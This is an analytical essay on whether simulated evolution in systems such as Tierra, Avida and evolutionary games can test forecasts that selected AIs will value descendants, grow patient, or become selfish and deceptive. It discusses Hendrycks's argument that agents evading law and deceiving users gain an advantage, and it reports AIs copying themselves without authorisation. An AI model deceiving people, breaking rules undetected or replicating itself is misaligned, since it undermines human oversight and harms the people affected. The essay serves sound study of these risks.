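# Can simulations of selection among artificial agents test claims about long-run AI values?

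## What do people predict about the values of selected AIs, and what would test it?

Simulated evolution is the study of populations of programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete. Biologists and computer scientists have run such populations since about 1990, mostly to learn about evolution. A smaller group of writers has used evolutionary reasoning to forecast what artificial agents will value after many generations of competition.

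In *Coming Commitment Conflicts*, the economist Robin Hanson predicts that if competition, variation and selection continue for long enough, the artificial creatures that come to dominate will take a long view of their future and see themselves as "directly and abstractly valuing having more distant descendants". In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023), director of the Center for AI Safety, expects the winners to be selfish, deceptive and power-seeking. Evidence for one forecast is not evidence for the other, because an agent that values its distant descendants could still be honest with others, and a deceptive agent may care only about the short term.

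### Selection, fitness and goals

Selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Hendrycks takes its three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: members of the population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential reproduction). Heredity doesn't require DNA, since later AI models also resemble earlier ones when a company customises last year's model or a rival imitates it.

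Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is an agent's value for some trait, such as patience, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Δ*z* is the average difference between those copies and the agent. Bars mark population averages. The covariance term measures selection and is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term measures the effect of copying. If copying errors tend to make agents more patient, patience will rise even without selection. This is called mutation bias, and it is why a simulation needs a neutral control, which is a run with copying and variation but no selection.

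Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves per generation or per unit of time. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* points out that biologists also use the word for an aim they attribute to the whole organism. It is easy to switch from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

Which agents leave more descendants can depend on how far ahead one counts. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model in which every agent picks one of two actions and their shared environment rewards only one. Suppose one action pays off in 70% of generations, and agents who pick the right action leave three offspring while the rest leave none. A lineage (an agent together with all its descendants) that always picks the likelier action expects 2.1 offspring per member in the next generation. A lineage in which 70% of members pick that action and 30%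 pick the other expects only 1.74. But the first lineage dies out the first time the other action pays off, while the mixed one grows by about 63% a generation over the long run.

The other distinction is between as-if goals and explicit goals. An as-if goal is one that an observer can use to predict an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent represents it. An explicit goal is one that the agent represents internally and uses to choose what to do. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* shows two ways a system can embody a goal by contrasting a set point in a thermostat's design with one in its program. An old analogue thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms and cuts the heating at 20 degrees. It has an as-if goal, because an observer can predict its behaviour by supposing that it aims at 20 degrees, though the number appears nowhere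 inside it. A digital thermostat has an explicit goal, because it stores the number in memory and compares each reading against it. Overwriting that number changes the target temperature and leaves the rest of the device unchanged.

Biologists often speak of organisms, and even genes, as if they had goals, describing them as choosing and trying. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* connects this habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". A gene may behave as if it wanted copies of itself, but this implies nothing about what goes on inside it.

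### Hanson's argument

Hanson's argument in *On Evolved Values* (2021) starts from the claim that evolution leaves creatures that do roughly whatever produces more descendants in the long run. If we use decision theory to describe such a creature's brain as beliefs and values that combine to pick the action with the highest expected value, those beliefs and values must produce about the same behaviour as accurate beliefs plus a desire for many descendants relative to rivals. Hanson limits this equivalence to the environments in which the creatures evolved.

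Humans act as if they wanted descendants, but Hanson says this behavior comes from a mess of opaque habits and desires rather than a clear desire for descendants. He argues that in diverse and changing environments, agents with a simple, abstract goal of having descendants should be better at working out which actions achieve it. Those agents would therefore leave more descendants, and he predicts that with enough further evolution, our successors will value descendants and know that they do.

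Hanson's argument depends almost entirely on that claim about varied environments. If a set of habits and an explicit aim lead to the same actions in every environment an agent encounters, they leave the same number of copies, and selection can't favor one over the other. The explicit aim helps only where the habits fail. Even there, the agent has to work out how its options affect its descendants accurately and quickly enough to beat a rival that has merely picked up a better habit. Hanson argues plausibly that this will happen, but he doesn't estimate how much variety it requires.

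*Extensive fitness and human cooperation* presents a theory somewhat similar to Hanson's, in which an organism carries an internal estimate of its own fitness. The lower the estimate, the more the organism varies, so it leaves bad states quickly and stays longer in good ones. This makes a high estimate a genuine goal of the organism, and only an estimate that tracks true fitness is stable over evolutionary time. If this is right, selection can put something like fitness inside an agent. But a creature could carry such an estimate without any notion of what a descendant is, which falls well short of knowing abstractly what it values.

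Hanson thinks the conclusion holds for biological and artificial descendants in almost any environment, given enough selection for long enough. If mobs punish people who break their norms, he expects agents to evolve to please mobs as a way to have descendants. If a world government decides who may reproduce, he expects them to evolve to win influence over it. He thinks it matters little whether individuals reproduce or whole teams and communities do. He sees no way to avoid this outcome except to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he doubts that doing so is worthwhile. He concedes in a postscript that there may be many equilibria, in some of which maximising reproduction also happens to maximise other things people want.

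This generality makes the prediction hard to test, because a defender can attribute any negative result to too little selection. Hanson also counts among the "details" whether agents would care more about risks that strike all their descendants at once, but in Lo and Zhao's model this determines which lineage survives.

Hanson has since partly changed his mind. In *More On Evolved Values*, he still expects agents to know, somewhere inside, that they want long-term evolutionary impact. But he now compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression and show which coalition the agent belongs to. He expects the conscious mind to profess other values, so asking an evolved agent what it wants is a poor test of his current view.

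*Long Views Are Coming* makes a separate argument for the prediction about patience. Hanson describes history as a competition to control the distant future that has so far produced almost entirely short-term behaviour. Predators plan over part of a chase, farmers over a year, and modern organisations over a few years, beyond which they fail badly. Machine learning systems mostly react to their immediate situation, even when developers select them for how a game ends. Hanson thinks this is because long-range planning is hard. He expects competition to keep producing units that plan better, until those that both care about the distant future and can plan for it have enough of an advantage to dominate. Caring about the future and planning for it are different traits, so if a simulation combines them, researchers could easily attribute the success of one to the other.

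### Hendrycks's argument, and who does the selecting

Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He thinks natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, as competition among companies and militaries makes safety measures less effective. He also thinks natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the conditions under which it produces altruism will mostly be absent between AIs and people.

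He argues that an agent that follows the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has an advantage over one that follows "never break the law". It has all the other agent's options and more, so it does better whenever an undetected crime would pay. He also argues that selection favors deception for a similar reason, since people adopt products that only appear useful as well as products that are useful.

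Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not motive. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no intentions, but it drives an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with co-authors, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. If the definition left out the expense and "selfish" meant only "good at spreading", selection would produce selfishness by definition and no simulation could test the claim. Because the definition mentions only expense to humans, AIs could cooperate well with one another and still fit the prediction.

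Simulations can help test the premise about selfishness, but they can do little to test the premise that selection will dominate AI development, because that premise is about companies, militaries and regulators.

Predictions about the values of selected AIs depend heavily on who decides which systems get copied. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which AI systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and compete in an open environment without anyone choosing the winners. They write that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich disagree with Hendrycks, arguing that selection of AI so far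 looks more like the domestication of animals.

The boundary between the breeding and ecosystem scenarios is not always obvious. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and a benchmark score largely determines which of them produce offspring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reports that Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards an ecosystem, and answers that people still set the benchmarks. Boudry seems right about who does the selecting, but that does not make the breeding safe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders can test only a system's outward behaviour, which limits their chance of catching rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers, which could lead from breeding to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh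 (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, like the distinction but want measurable thresholds for it. Such thresholds are easy to define in a simulation, because the programmer knows exactly what determines which agents leave copies.

### Four hypotheses and their tests

Readers asked early on for simulations or models of these predictions. One replied to *Coming Commitment Conflicts* that Hanson's premise was underspecified relative to his conclusion, that the long view need not follow, and that he should develop a simulation to support the thought experiment. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asked Hendrycks for a model, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. Cowen wanted it to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce the AIs that please them, and that people can write contracts that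 give AIs incentives to do the work.

Theorists have begun to answer this question. Lo and Zhao have a companion model of when selection in mixed human and artificial populations produces AI behaviour that benefits humans. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) shows that when AIs design their successors, long-run success depends on how well the whole future lineage designs successful descendants, and that fitness need not rise without further assumptions. But a theorem covers only the traits its author included. To find out what evolves when several routes are open, researchers have to simulate a population, and to test the two forecasts this way, they need to restate them as four hypotheses.

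**Patience.** Over many generations, selection lowers agents' discount rate, the rate at which they value a reward less as it is delayed. The discount rate must be heritable and free to vary, planning ability must vary separately from it, and the world must offer real trades between a little now and more later. Researchers can measure the rate by offering agents a series of choices between one unit of food now and two units after five, fifty or five hundred steps. A discount rate no lower than in the neutral control, in worlds where waiting leaves more descendants, would count against the hypothesis. Some remaining impatience would not refute it, because the best rate in theory is not always zero. These choices can show only that agents act as if they had a goal, since even a plant whose seeds lie dormant through a drought would pass such a test.

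**Valuing descendants.** Some people predict that selection in varied environments will produce agents with the explicit goal of having descendants. This is by far the hardest of the four predictions to test, because the agents' strategies must be able to represent such a goal. A lookup table that pairs each situation with a response can't represent one, so if agents built this way didn't evolve the goal, that wouldn't count against the prediction. The agents must be able to predict consequences, and they must be able to vary in whether they use those predictions to pursue descendants or stand-ins such as food and safety.

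Behaviour in familiar surroundings will not distinguish these agents, for the reason Hanson gives, so the experimenter has to move them somewhere new. Suppose red food has always been nourishing but now sterilises whoever eats it, and the agents can learn this. An agent that values food will keep eating it, while one that values descendants will stop. But an agent might also stop because its population has evolved a quick aversion to whatever lowers its birth rate. It is therefore worth altering the supposed goal inside the agents as well and checking that their choices change to match, as with the number in the digital thermostat.

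The hypothesis would be weakened if agents that could represent the goal faced varied worlds for many generations and still relied on proxies for it. Hanson's defender can always reply that selection needed more generations. Starting some runs with a majority of agents that explicitly value the goal would partly address this objection. If they lose ground to agents with cruder drives, the explanation can't be that evolution had too little time to find them, though they could still have been poorly designed.

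The **selfishness** hypothesis is that selection favours agents that spread in ways that harm others. To test it, a simulation needs a heritable tendency to help or harm, and helping must reduce the number of copies the helper makes of itself. The experimenter can then count the copies each side gains and loses, and ignore motives. Relatives complicate the count, because an agent that gives up offspring to save its siblings may still be spreading its own variant. Helpful variants that hold or increase their share against selfish ones, even when they help non-relatives, would be evidence against the general hypothesis. Testing Hendrycks's version also requires a second population that stands for humans, whose welfare the agents can raise or lower. A simulation with only one kind of agent can show whether the agents exploit each other, but not whether they would exploit humans. Runs should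 also cover both breeder and ecosystem settings, because Hendrycks fears what agents will do once people lose control, and helpful agents that thrive only under a breeder are no evidence against that.

**Deception.** The hypothesis is that selection favours agents that send false signals about themselves or their actions. A simulation can test this only if signals can vary independently of the facts and responses to them affect which agents leave copies. To support the hypothesis, Boudry sensibly requires that deceptiveness be heritable, that it raise fitness in the environment where selection happens, and that deceivers outcompete honest agents over many generations. The test measures the gap between signal and fact, and how many extra copies that gap brings. It would count against the hypothesis if honest agents displaced deceivers even though receivers could not check every signal.

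Researchers should not fix the payoff from lying in advance. Harris proves that if deception and usefulness each add to fitness, agents that optimise fitness will evolve both, which is unsurprising given the assumption. A simulation is more informative if the agents receiving signals evolve too, because they can learn to check signals or ignore them, and the payoff from a false signal can then change with the population.

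## How do Tierra, Avida and evolutionary game simulations work?

Biologists built some of the standard evolution simulators to watch evolution happen, and game theorists built others to explain why animals rarely fight to the death. Nobody designed them to test Hanson's or Hendrycks's forecasts. How a simulator's agents reproduce and what they are made of determine which of the four hypotheses it can test.

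### Tierra

Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change breaks the program. Steen Rasmussen ran into this problem when he added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory. So many of the mutants were unstable that scientific experiments were impossible, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013).

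A year later the ecologist Thomas Ray had a working alternative called Tierra. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes it as a simulated computer with a machine language meant to tolerate mutation. The language has only 32 instructions, none of which contains a numerical address. To find a piece of code, a program searches nearby memory for a matching marker, a short pattern of instructions that serve no other purpose. The programs could not spread like viruses because they ran only on the simulated computer and were just data to the real one.

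Ray wrote one 80-instruction program by hand and placed a single copy in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, which he called the soup. This ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It reserves a block of memory of that length, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and then releases the copy, which runs independently. Making the first copy takes 839 steps. A program can write only to its own memory and the block it has reserved, but it can read and run any program's code.

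A routine called the slicer gives each program a turn on the processor. Another, the reaper, starts killing programs when the soup is about 80% full, at around 375 programs. It always kills the program at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up, so faulty programs tend to die early and the rest mostly die in order of age. Variation comes from random bit flips, which occur roughly once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and also at a slower background rate.

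Tierra's best-known result is the emergence of parasites. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the marker 1100, and the ancestor's end has the marker 1110. If a mutation flips the third digit of 1100, the program finds an "end" in the middle of its own code, calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces an offspring of that length with no copying routine. This offspring can't reproduce alone. But its search for a copying routine continues into neighbouring memory, and if a complete program (a host) lies close enough, the offspring uses the host's routine to copy itself. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. When hosts become rare, the parasites fail to find a routine, accumulate errors and die, and the hosts recover.

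An arms race followed, in which parasite-resistant programs of 79 instructions evolved and 51-instruction parasites sometimes got past the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites", which take over the processor of any parasite that runs their code and use it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. In that population, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar programs, because each needed its neighbour to pass control back to it. Then 27-instruction cheaters invaded by sitting between two of these programs and capturing control as it passed from one to the other.

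Ray calls the 61-instruction programs social and attributes their sociality to the population's high relatedness. But he also thinks sociality spread because it let programs shrink, in this case to 24% below the ancestor's length. If so, the cooperation may have been a by-product of selection for small size.

Ray did not program any of these interactions, and a single flipped bit was enough to make a parasite. This fits Müller and colleagues' remark that parasitism arises even in very simple systems. It is weaker evidence for Hendrycks's forecast, partly because Ray let every program run every other program's code, so exploitation was easy from the start. Parasites also do their hosts no direct harm, apart from competing with them for space and processor time.

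Ray's claim that the creatures in Tierra "invent their own fitness functions" is only partly true, because Ray decides how a program's share of processor time depends on its length. When the rule favoured short programs, they shrank. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports genomes as short as 22 instructions, which needed 146 processor cycles to copy themselves instead of 839. When the rule favoured long programs, genomes usually grew, in one run to more than 23,000 instructions. Programs still win by competing, but Ray's rule strongly affects which kinds can win.

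### Avida

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993, and it has become the most widely used system of its kind. In *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003), Adami says the most important difference from Tierra is that researchers can reward programs for performing computations.

In the version that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used for *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), 3,600 programs live on a grid, one to a cell. Each has a circular genome written in 26 possible instructions, and its own simulated processor. Its life goes as follows:

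1. The program receives energy, and each unit pays for running one instruction. Its supply depends on the length of its genome multiplied by the rewards it has earned.
2. It runs its instructions in order, apart from occasional jumps. Some of them copy the genome into new memory, one instruction at a time. A copying error changes about one instruction in 400, and about 5% of copied genomes gain an extra instruction while another 5% lose one.
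3. Other instructions read in strings of 32 ones and zeros, process them and output a result. If all 32 digits match the correct answer to a rewarded logic function, the program's energy supply goes up. The easiest functions double it and the hardest multiplies it by 32, but each pays only once in a lifetime.
4. When the copy is complete, the program divides. The offspring lands at random in the parent's cell or one of the eight around it, and the program already there dies.

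A program that earns more energy runs faster, so it usually copies itself sooner and overwrites its neighbours more often, without an outside judge picking the survivors.

Lenski and colleagues studied how evolution could build a feature too complex to appear all at once. They chose EQU, a function that compares two strings and outputs 1 where they agree and 0 where they differ. The language has only one logic instruction, "not and", and EQU needs at least five uses of it, more than any of the other eight functions they rewarded. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 were blank filler. Each population evolved for the equivalent of almost 16,000 ancestral generations.

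When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, even though those populations produced more genomes (21.5 million on average, against 12.2 million). Evolving EQU did not depend on a reward for any particular simpler function. The researchers also ran ten populations under each of the 36 ways of withdrawing the reward from one or two simpler functions. EQU evolved in 124 of those 360 populations, including at least one under every set of rewards.

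They could also trace the complete ancestry of the winners. In one population, EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change from the ancestor, and it depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions. The change just before it had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Yet EQU depended on that harmful change, because it disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had biased the experiment by rewarding the intermediate steps. They answer that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. This seems right, and it matters for Hanson's prediction about valuing descendants. An agent with that goal would need some ability to predict the consequences of its actions. If a simulated world gives no advantage to crude versions of that ability, the goal may never evolve, even if it would be very useful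 once fully developed.

### Evolved robots

In evolutionary robotics, an algorithm copies the genomes; they don't copy themselves. A genome is typically a list of numbers that sets the connection strengths in a small neural network, which turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. The experimenter gives each robot, real or simulated, a trial at some task and scores it. The algorithm then copies the high scorers' genomes, with mutations and often some mixing between parents, to make the next generation. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes projects that range from three physical robots over 10 generations to a population of 1,000 over 300 generations. Some evolve bodies instead of controllers, including one in which the genome set the length and stiffness of a swimming robot's tail.

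What evolves depends heavily on the score. Winfield describes an experiment in which Clune and colleagues evolved simulated networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. When they selected for performance alone, the networks did not divide into modules and were slow to adapt to new environments. The networks became modular and adapted faster when the researchers also selected for fewer connections. The researchers had not scored adaptability, so someone who saw it in the winners could easily have misread what selection had favoured.

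### Evolutionary games and the replicator equation

Evolutionary games leave out nearly all of this machinery. Each agent has a fixed strategy, meets other agents, and leaves offspring according to how well it does against them. The offspring inherit the strategy. For a large, well-mixed population, a modeller can ignore individuals and follow each strategy's share of the population with the replicator equation:

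$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f})$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of strategy *i*, $\dot{x}_i$ is how fast that share is changing, $f_i$ is the strategy's fitness and $\bar{f}$ is the average fitness of the population. A strategy spreads while it does better than average. When generations are separate, a strategy's new share is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average, which is the form that *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* uses:

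$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar{f}}$$

*Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025) traces evolutionary game theory to a 1973 model of animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals compete for a benefit *b*. Hawks fight for it and doves back down. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole benefit, and two doves share it equally. Two hawks each get (*b* − *c*)/2 on average, where *c* is the cost of serious injury.

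Suppose that *b* is 4 and *c* is 8, and that every animal would leave two offspring without any contest. A hawk then leaves no offspring after meeting another hawk and six after meeting a dove. A dove leaves two after meeting a hawk and four after meeting another dove. If 10% of the population are hawks, hawks average 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 offspring and doves average 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8. The population as a whole averages 3.96, so the hawks' share in the next generation rises to 0.1 × 5.4 / 3.96, or 13.6%.

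| Generation | Share of hawks | Offspring per hawk | Offspring per dove | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.40 | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 13.6% | 5.18 | 3.73 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 18.0% | 4.92 | 3.64 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 4.63 | 3.54 | 3.79 |

Hawks reach about 47% by the tenth generation and level off at 50%, where both strategies leave three offspring. Until then, hawks leave more offspring than doves in every generation, yet the population's average falls from almost four offspring to three. So "selection favours hawks" means that hawks do better than doves, and everybody can still end up worse off.

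The equation contains no mutation, so a strategy that is absent at the start never appears. Simulations of individual players can add mutation, chance and fixed neighbours, but they are still limited to the strategies the modeller has made possible. Tarnita and Traulsen criticise the equation for treating the game as the only reason some agents reproduce more than others. They show that when a population can't grow without limit, a type that multiplies faster for reasons unrelated to the game can survive a game it would otherwise lose. For example, an agent that others routinely exploit might persist because copying it takes few resources, and a model that includes only the game would wrongly predict its extinction.

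### Separating selection from copying

When a trait changes in a simulation, the Price equation shows how much of the change is due to selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in terms of relative fitness *w*, the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the population average:

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term measures the effect of selection, and the second measures the effect of changes during copying, with each parent weighted by how many copies it leaves. An agent's copies make up *w* times its old share of the population, so the new average is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)). Subtracting the old average leaves the two terms above, because *w* averages 1.

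Suppose half the agents in a population will wait 2 steps for a larger meal and half will wait 6, so the average wait is 4 steps. The impatient agents leave one copy each and the patient ones leave three, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. Copying errors reduce the time a copy will wait by half a step on average, compared with its parent.

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = \frac{0.5 \times 2 + 1.5 \times 6}{2} - 4 = +1$$

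$$\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z) = \frac{0.5 \times (-0.5) + 1.5 \times (-0.5)}{2} = -0.5$$

Average patience rises by half a step, to 4.5. Selection added a full step and copying took half of it away.

In a neutral control for this population, patience would fall by half a step per generation, which reveals the mutation bias. The control would be less reliable if copying errors affected patient and impatient agents differently, because selection changes which agents do most of the copying. Patient agents in a small population may also leave more copies in one generation by chance. Gardner therefore uses the expected number of copies an agent leaves instead of the actual number. In practice, that means running the simulation many times.

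The Price equation follows from definitions alone, so it doesn't predict anything. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer's joke that a team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly this, and that the equation is valuable because it gives a general definition of selection. The criticism matters little for simulations, because the experimenter can record every parent and offspring and use the equation for bookkeeping.

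### How the systems compare

| System | What determines fitness | What offspring inherit | Explicit goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processor time | A whole program, including any copying routine | None |
| Avida | Competition, plus rewards that researchers choose | A whole program, including its copying instructions | None in standard organisms |
| Evolved robots | A score that the experimenter defines | Numbers that specify a controller or body | Possible if the controller can represent one |
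| Evolutionary games | Payoffs that the modeller defines, and the mix of strategies | A strategy | None in a fixed strategy |

Evolutionary robotics is a small-scale breeder scenario, and Tierra is the closest of the four to an ecosystem scenario. Avida is harder to classify because researchers decide which computations to reward but don't choose which programs reproduce. Boudry argues that people still set the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the same reasoning would put Avida closer to breeding.

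What offspring inherit limits the kinds of exploitation that can evolve. Tierra's parasites were possible because the copying routine was part of each program, where mutation could remove it and neighbouring programs could use it. A robot controller can't use another controller's copying routine, because the experimenter's software does the copying. This matters for Hendrycks's forecast because a simulation can't show agents seizing control of reproduction if they have no access to it.

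The most serious limitation is that agents in these simulations can reproduce without having goals. The nearest thing to an explicit goal in Tierra's ancestor is its own length, which it calculates to determine when to stop copying. Changing that number changes the offspring, as the 45-instruction parasites show. But the program doesn't use it to choose between courses of action, and nothing in the program represents having offspring as an outcome. An even starker case is the Avida organism that *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* (Ortega, Wulff and Fortuna, 2023) calls "merely viable", which performs no logic operation and can only produce offspring. It has no goal of reproducing, even though it does nothing else. Players in evolutionary games don't need such a goal either. According to *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, they don't have to be rational, only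 to have strategies that pass to their progeny.

Researchers have used Avida to study help among relatives and the evolution of mutation rates. Such experiments can bear on selfishness and as-if patience, but they can't test whether selection produces agents that explicitly value descendants, however many generations they run. A standard Avida organism takes in only random strings of digits, which contain no information about its offspring or its future, so even an organism that could make predictions would have nothing useful to predict. Ray notes that instruction sets similar to Tierra's can in principle carry out any computation, but running the programs for longer wouldn't supply the missing information.

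## How patient should selection make an agent, according to theory?

Biologists' standard rule for when an organism should delay reproducing gives a benchmark for the patience hypothesis. The right delay depends on how fast the rest of the population is growing, so selection can favour reproducing early even when success is measured over a very long run.

### The growth-plus-mortality rule

Suppose an agent can make 100 copies of itself now, or wait one period and make 105. It has a 1% chance of dying during the wait, so waiting yields 103.95 copies on average. But copies made now can make copies of their own in the meantime. If the population grows by 3% a period, the 100 will have become 103 by the time the waiting agent reproduces, so waiting is slightly better. If it grows by 10%, the 100 will have become 110, so copying immediately is better.

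In general, if *g* is the gain from waiting one period, *S* the chance of surviving the wait and λ the factor by which the population grows, waiting pays when

$$S(1+g) > \lambda$$

When the rates are small, this means roughly that the gain must exceed population growth plus mortality. In the example, 5% is more than 3% + 1% but less than 10% + 1%. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies the rule to the age at which an organism should mature. The organism should delay as long as its potential fertility is growing faster than population growth plus mortality. If mortality changes with age, only juvenile mortality counts. The paper also shows that when a reward grows from zero by a fixed amount each period, the best wait is one divided by the discount rate, which is 25 periods at 4% and about nine at 11%.

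Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the rule for agents that can reproduce at several ages. If an agent has $x_1$ offspring at age one, $x_2$ at age two and so on, its type grows at a rate fixed by

$$\Phi = x_1 + \frac{x_2}{\Phi} + \frac{x_3}{\Phi^2} + \dots \qquad \text{where } \Phi = \frac{\lambda}{S}$$

Selection favours the schedule of births with the highest Φ, so the winners act as if each period of delay divides the value of an offspring by Φ. Survival doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so if mortality rises from 1% to 3% at every age, population growth falls from 3% to about 1%, but the discount rate stays at about 4%. An experimenter who makes a simulated world deadlier may therefore see no change in patience.

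### Why a long view can look impatient

This is consistent with Hanson's prediction that selection will eventually produce agents with a long view. Consider an agent that cares only about its lineage's share of the population in the distant future and doesn't mind when its offspring are born. If it copies itself now, it gets 100 copies in a population of 1,000, a 10% share that they will keep on average if they reproduce at the same rate as everyone else. If it waits while the population grows by 10%, it gets 103.95 copies among 1,100, or about 9.5%. So it copies itself now to get the larger share in the distant future.

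Such an agent has no pure time preference: it doesn't value an outcome less just because it comes later. It still discounts later offspring when the population is growing, because each one is a smaller fraction of a larger population. Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, justifies discounting for population growth this way, weighting each birth by one over the population's size at the time. Discounting for mortality isn't a pure time preference either, since it only reflects the chance that the agent will die before the outcome arrives.

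Hanson recognized by 1997 that selection for patience need not produce slow, contemplative beings. In a mailing-list post that year, *Re: Evolved Preferences*, he remarks that the patient immortals of science fiction lack the growth rate these models predict, which is "as fast as possible".

I would therefore expect a long-view agent and one with a built-in discount rate of 11% to make the same choices while growth stays at 10% and mortality at 1%. If growth falls to 3%, the agent with the fixed rate remains as impatient as before, while the long-view agent, which cares about its final share, becomes more patient, provided it notices the change.

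### Relatedness and ageing

The growth-plus-mortality rule predicts far more patience than people show. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' annual mortality runs from 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty, and that human population growth averaged about zero over two million years. Yet some studies put people's discount rates as high as 12% to 20% a year.

Rogers's explanation for part of human impatience is sexual reproduction. Suppose a mother can give something up now so that her daughter benefits one generation later, when the daughter is the age the mother is now. A rare gene in the mother has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter. For the gene to gain, the benefit must be at least twice the cost, and more if the population is growing. With a generation of *T* years and population growth of ρ, the discount rate is

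$$i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + \rho$$

With no growth and a generation of 28.9 years, this comes to 2.4% a year. A grandchild has a one-quarter chance of carrying the gene, so the required benefit doubles with each generation.

An agent that copies itself exactly has a relatedness of one to its offspring, so the ln 2 becomes ln 1, or zero, and only population growth remains. Rogers leaves out the risk that the recipient dies before the benefit arrives, which would have to be added. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* reaches a matching result for a single-sex population, where transfers between generations bring the interest rate down to the rate of population growth. Copying errors matter only if they remove the trait that makes the agent save. If one copy in a hundred loses it, the extra discount is about 1% per generation. Hanson's 1997 post considers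 much less faithful copying, in which the future person who benefits has a 10% chance of holding a cultural idea, and concludes that such ideas would favor more impatience than genes do.

Rogers's argument depends heavily on ageing. A mother who didn't age could keep the later benefit for herself, at a relatedness of one, so she would have no reason to give it to her daughter, at a relatedness of one half. A mother who ages gives it to her daughter because the daughter will by then have more reproductive life left, as Robson and Szentes (2008) explain in a comment on Rogers's paper. Most programs don't wear out, so they also lack this reason for discounting, although Tierra's reaper imposes something like ageing by killing programs roughly in order of age.

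Robson and Szentes also show that Rogers's 2% figure doesn't follow. A mother of 20 and a mother of 30 can each save for a newborn daughter until the daughter reaches her mother's current age. Halving the value over 20 years implies an interest rate of about 3.5%, while halving it over 30 years implies 2.3%, so no single rate fits both. It is also uncertain whether sex makes agents more or less patient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev find in a later model (*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, 2012) that sex leads parents to favour their own survival over their offspring's. Adults who are more likely to survive have more reason to wait, so sex may increase patience.

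### Risks that strike everyone at once

Robson and Samuelson explain human impatience differently, and their explanation also applies to programs. Some deaths are independent, like accidents, and others are shared, as in an epidemic or a drought. At the same average death rate, shared deaths slow long-run population growth more than independent ones. In the extreme case, where a coin toss each generation decides whether everyone lives or everyone dies, the population is certain to go extinct eventually, however many offspring its survivors have.

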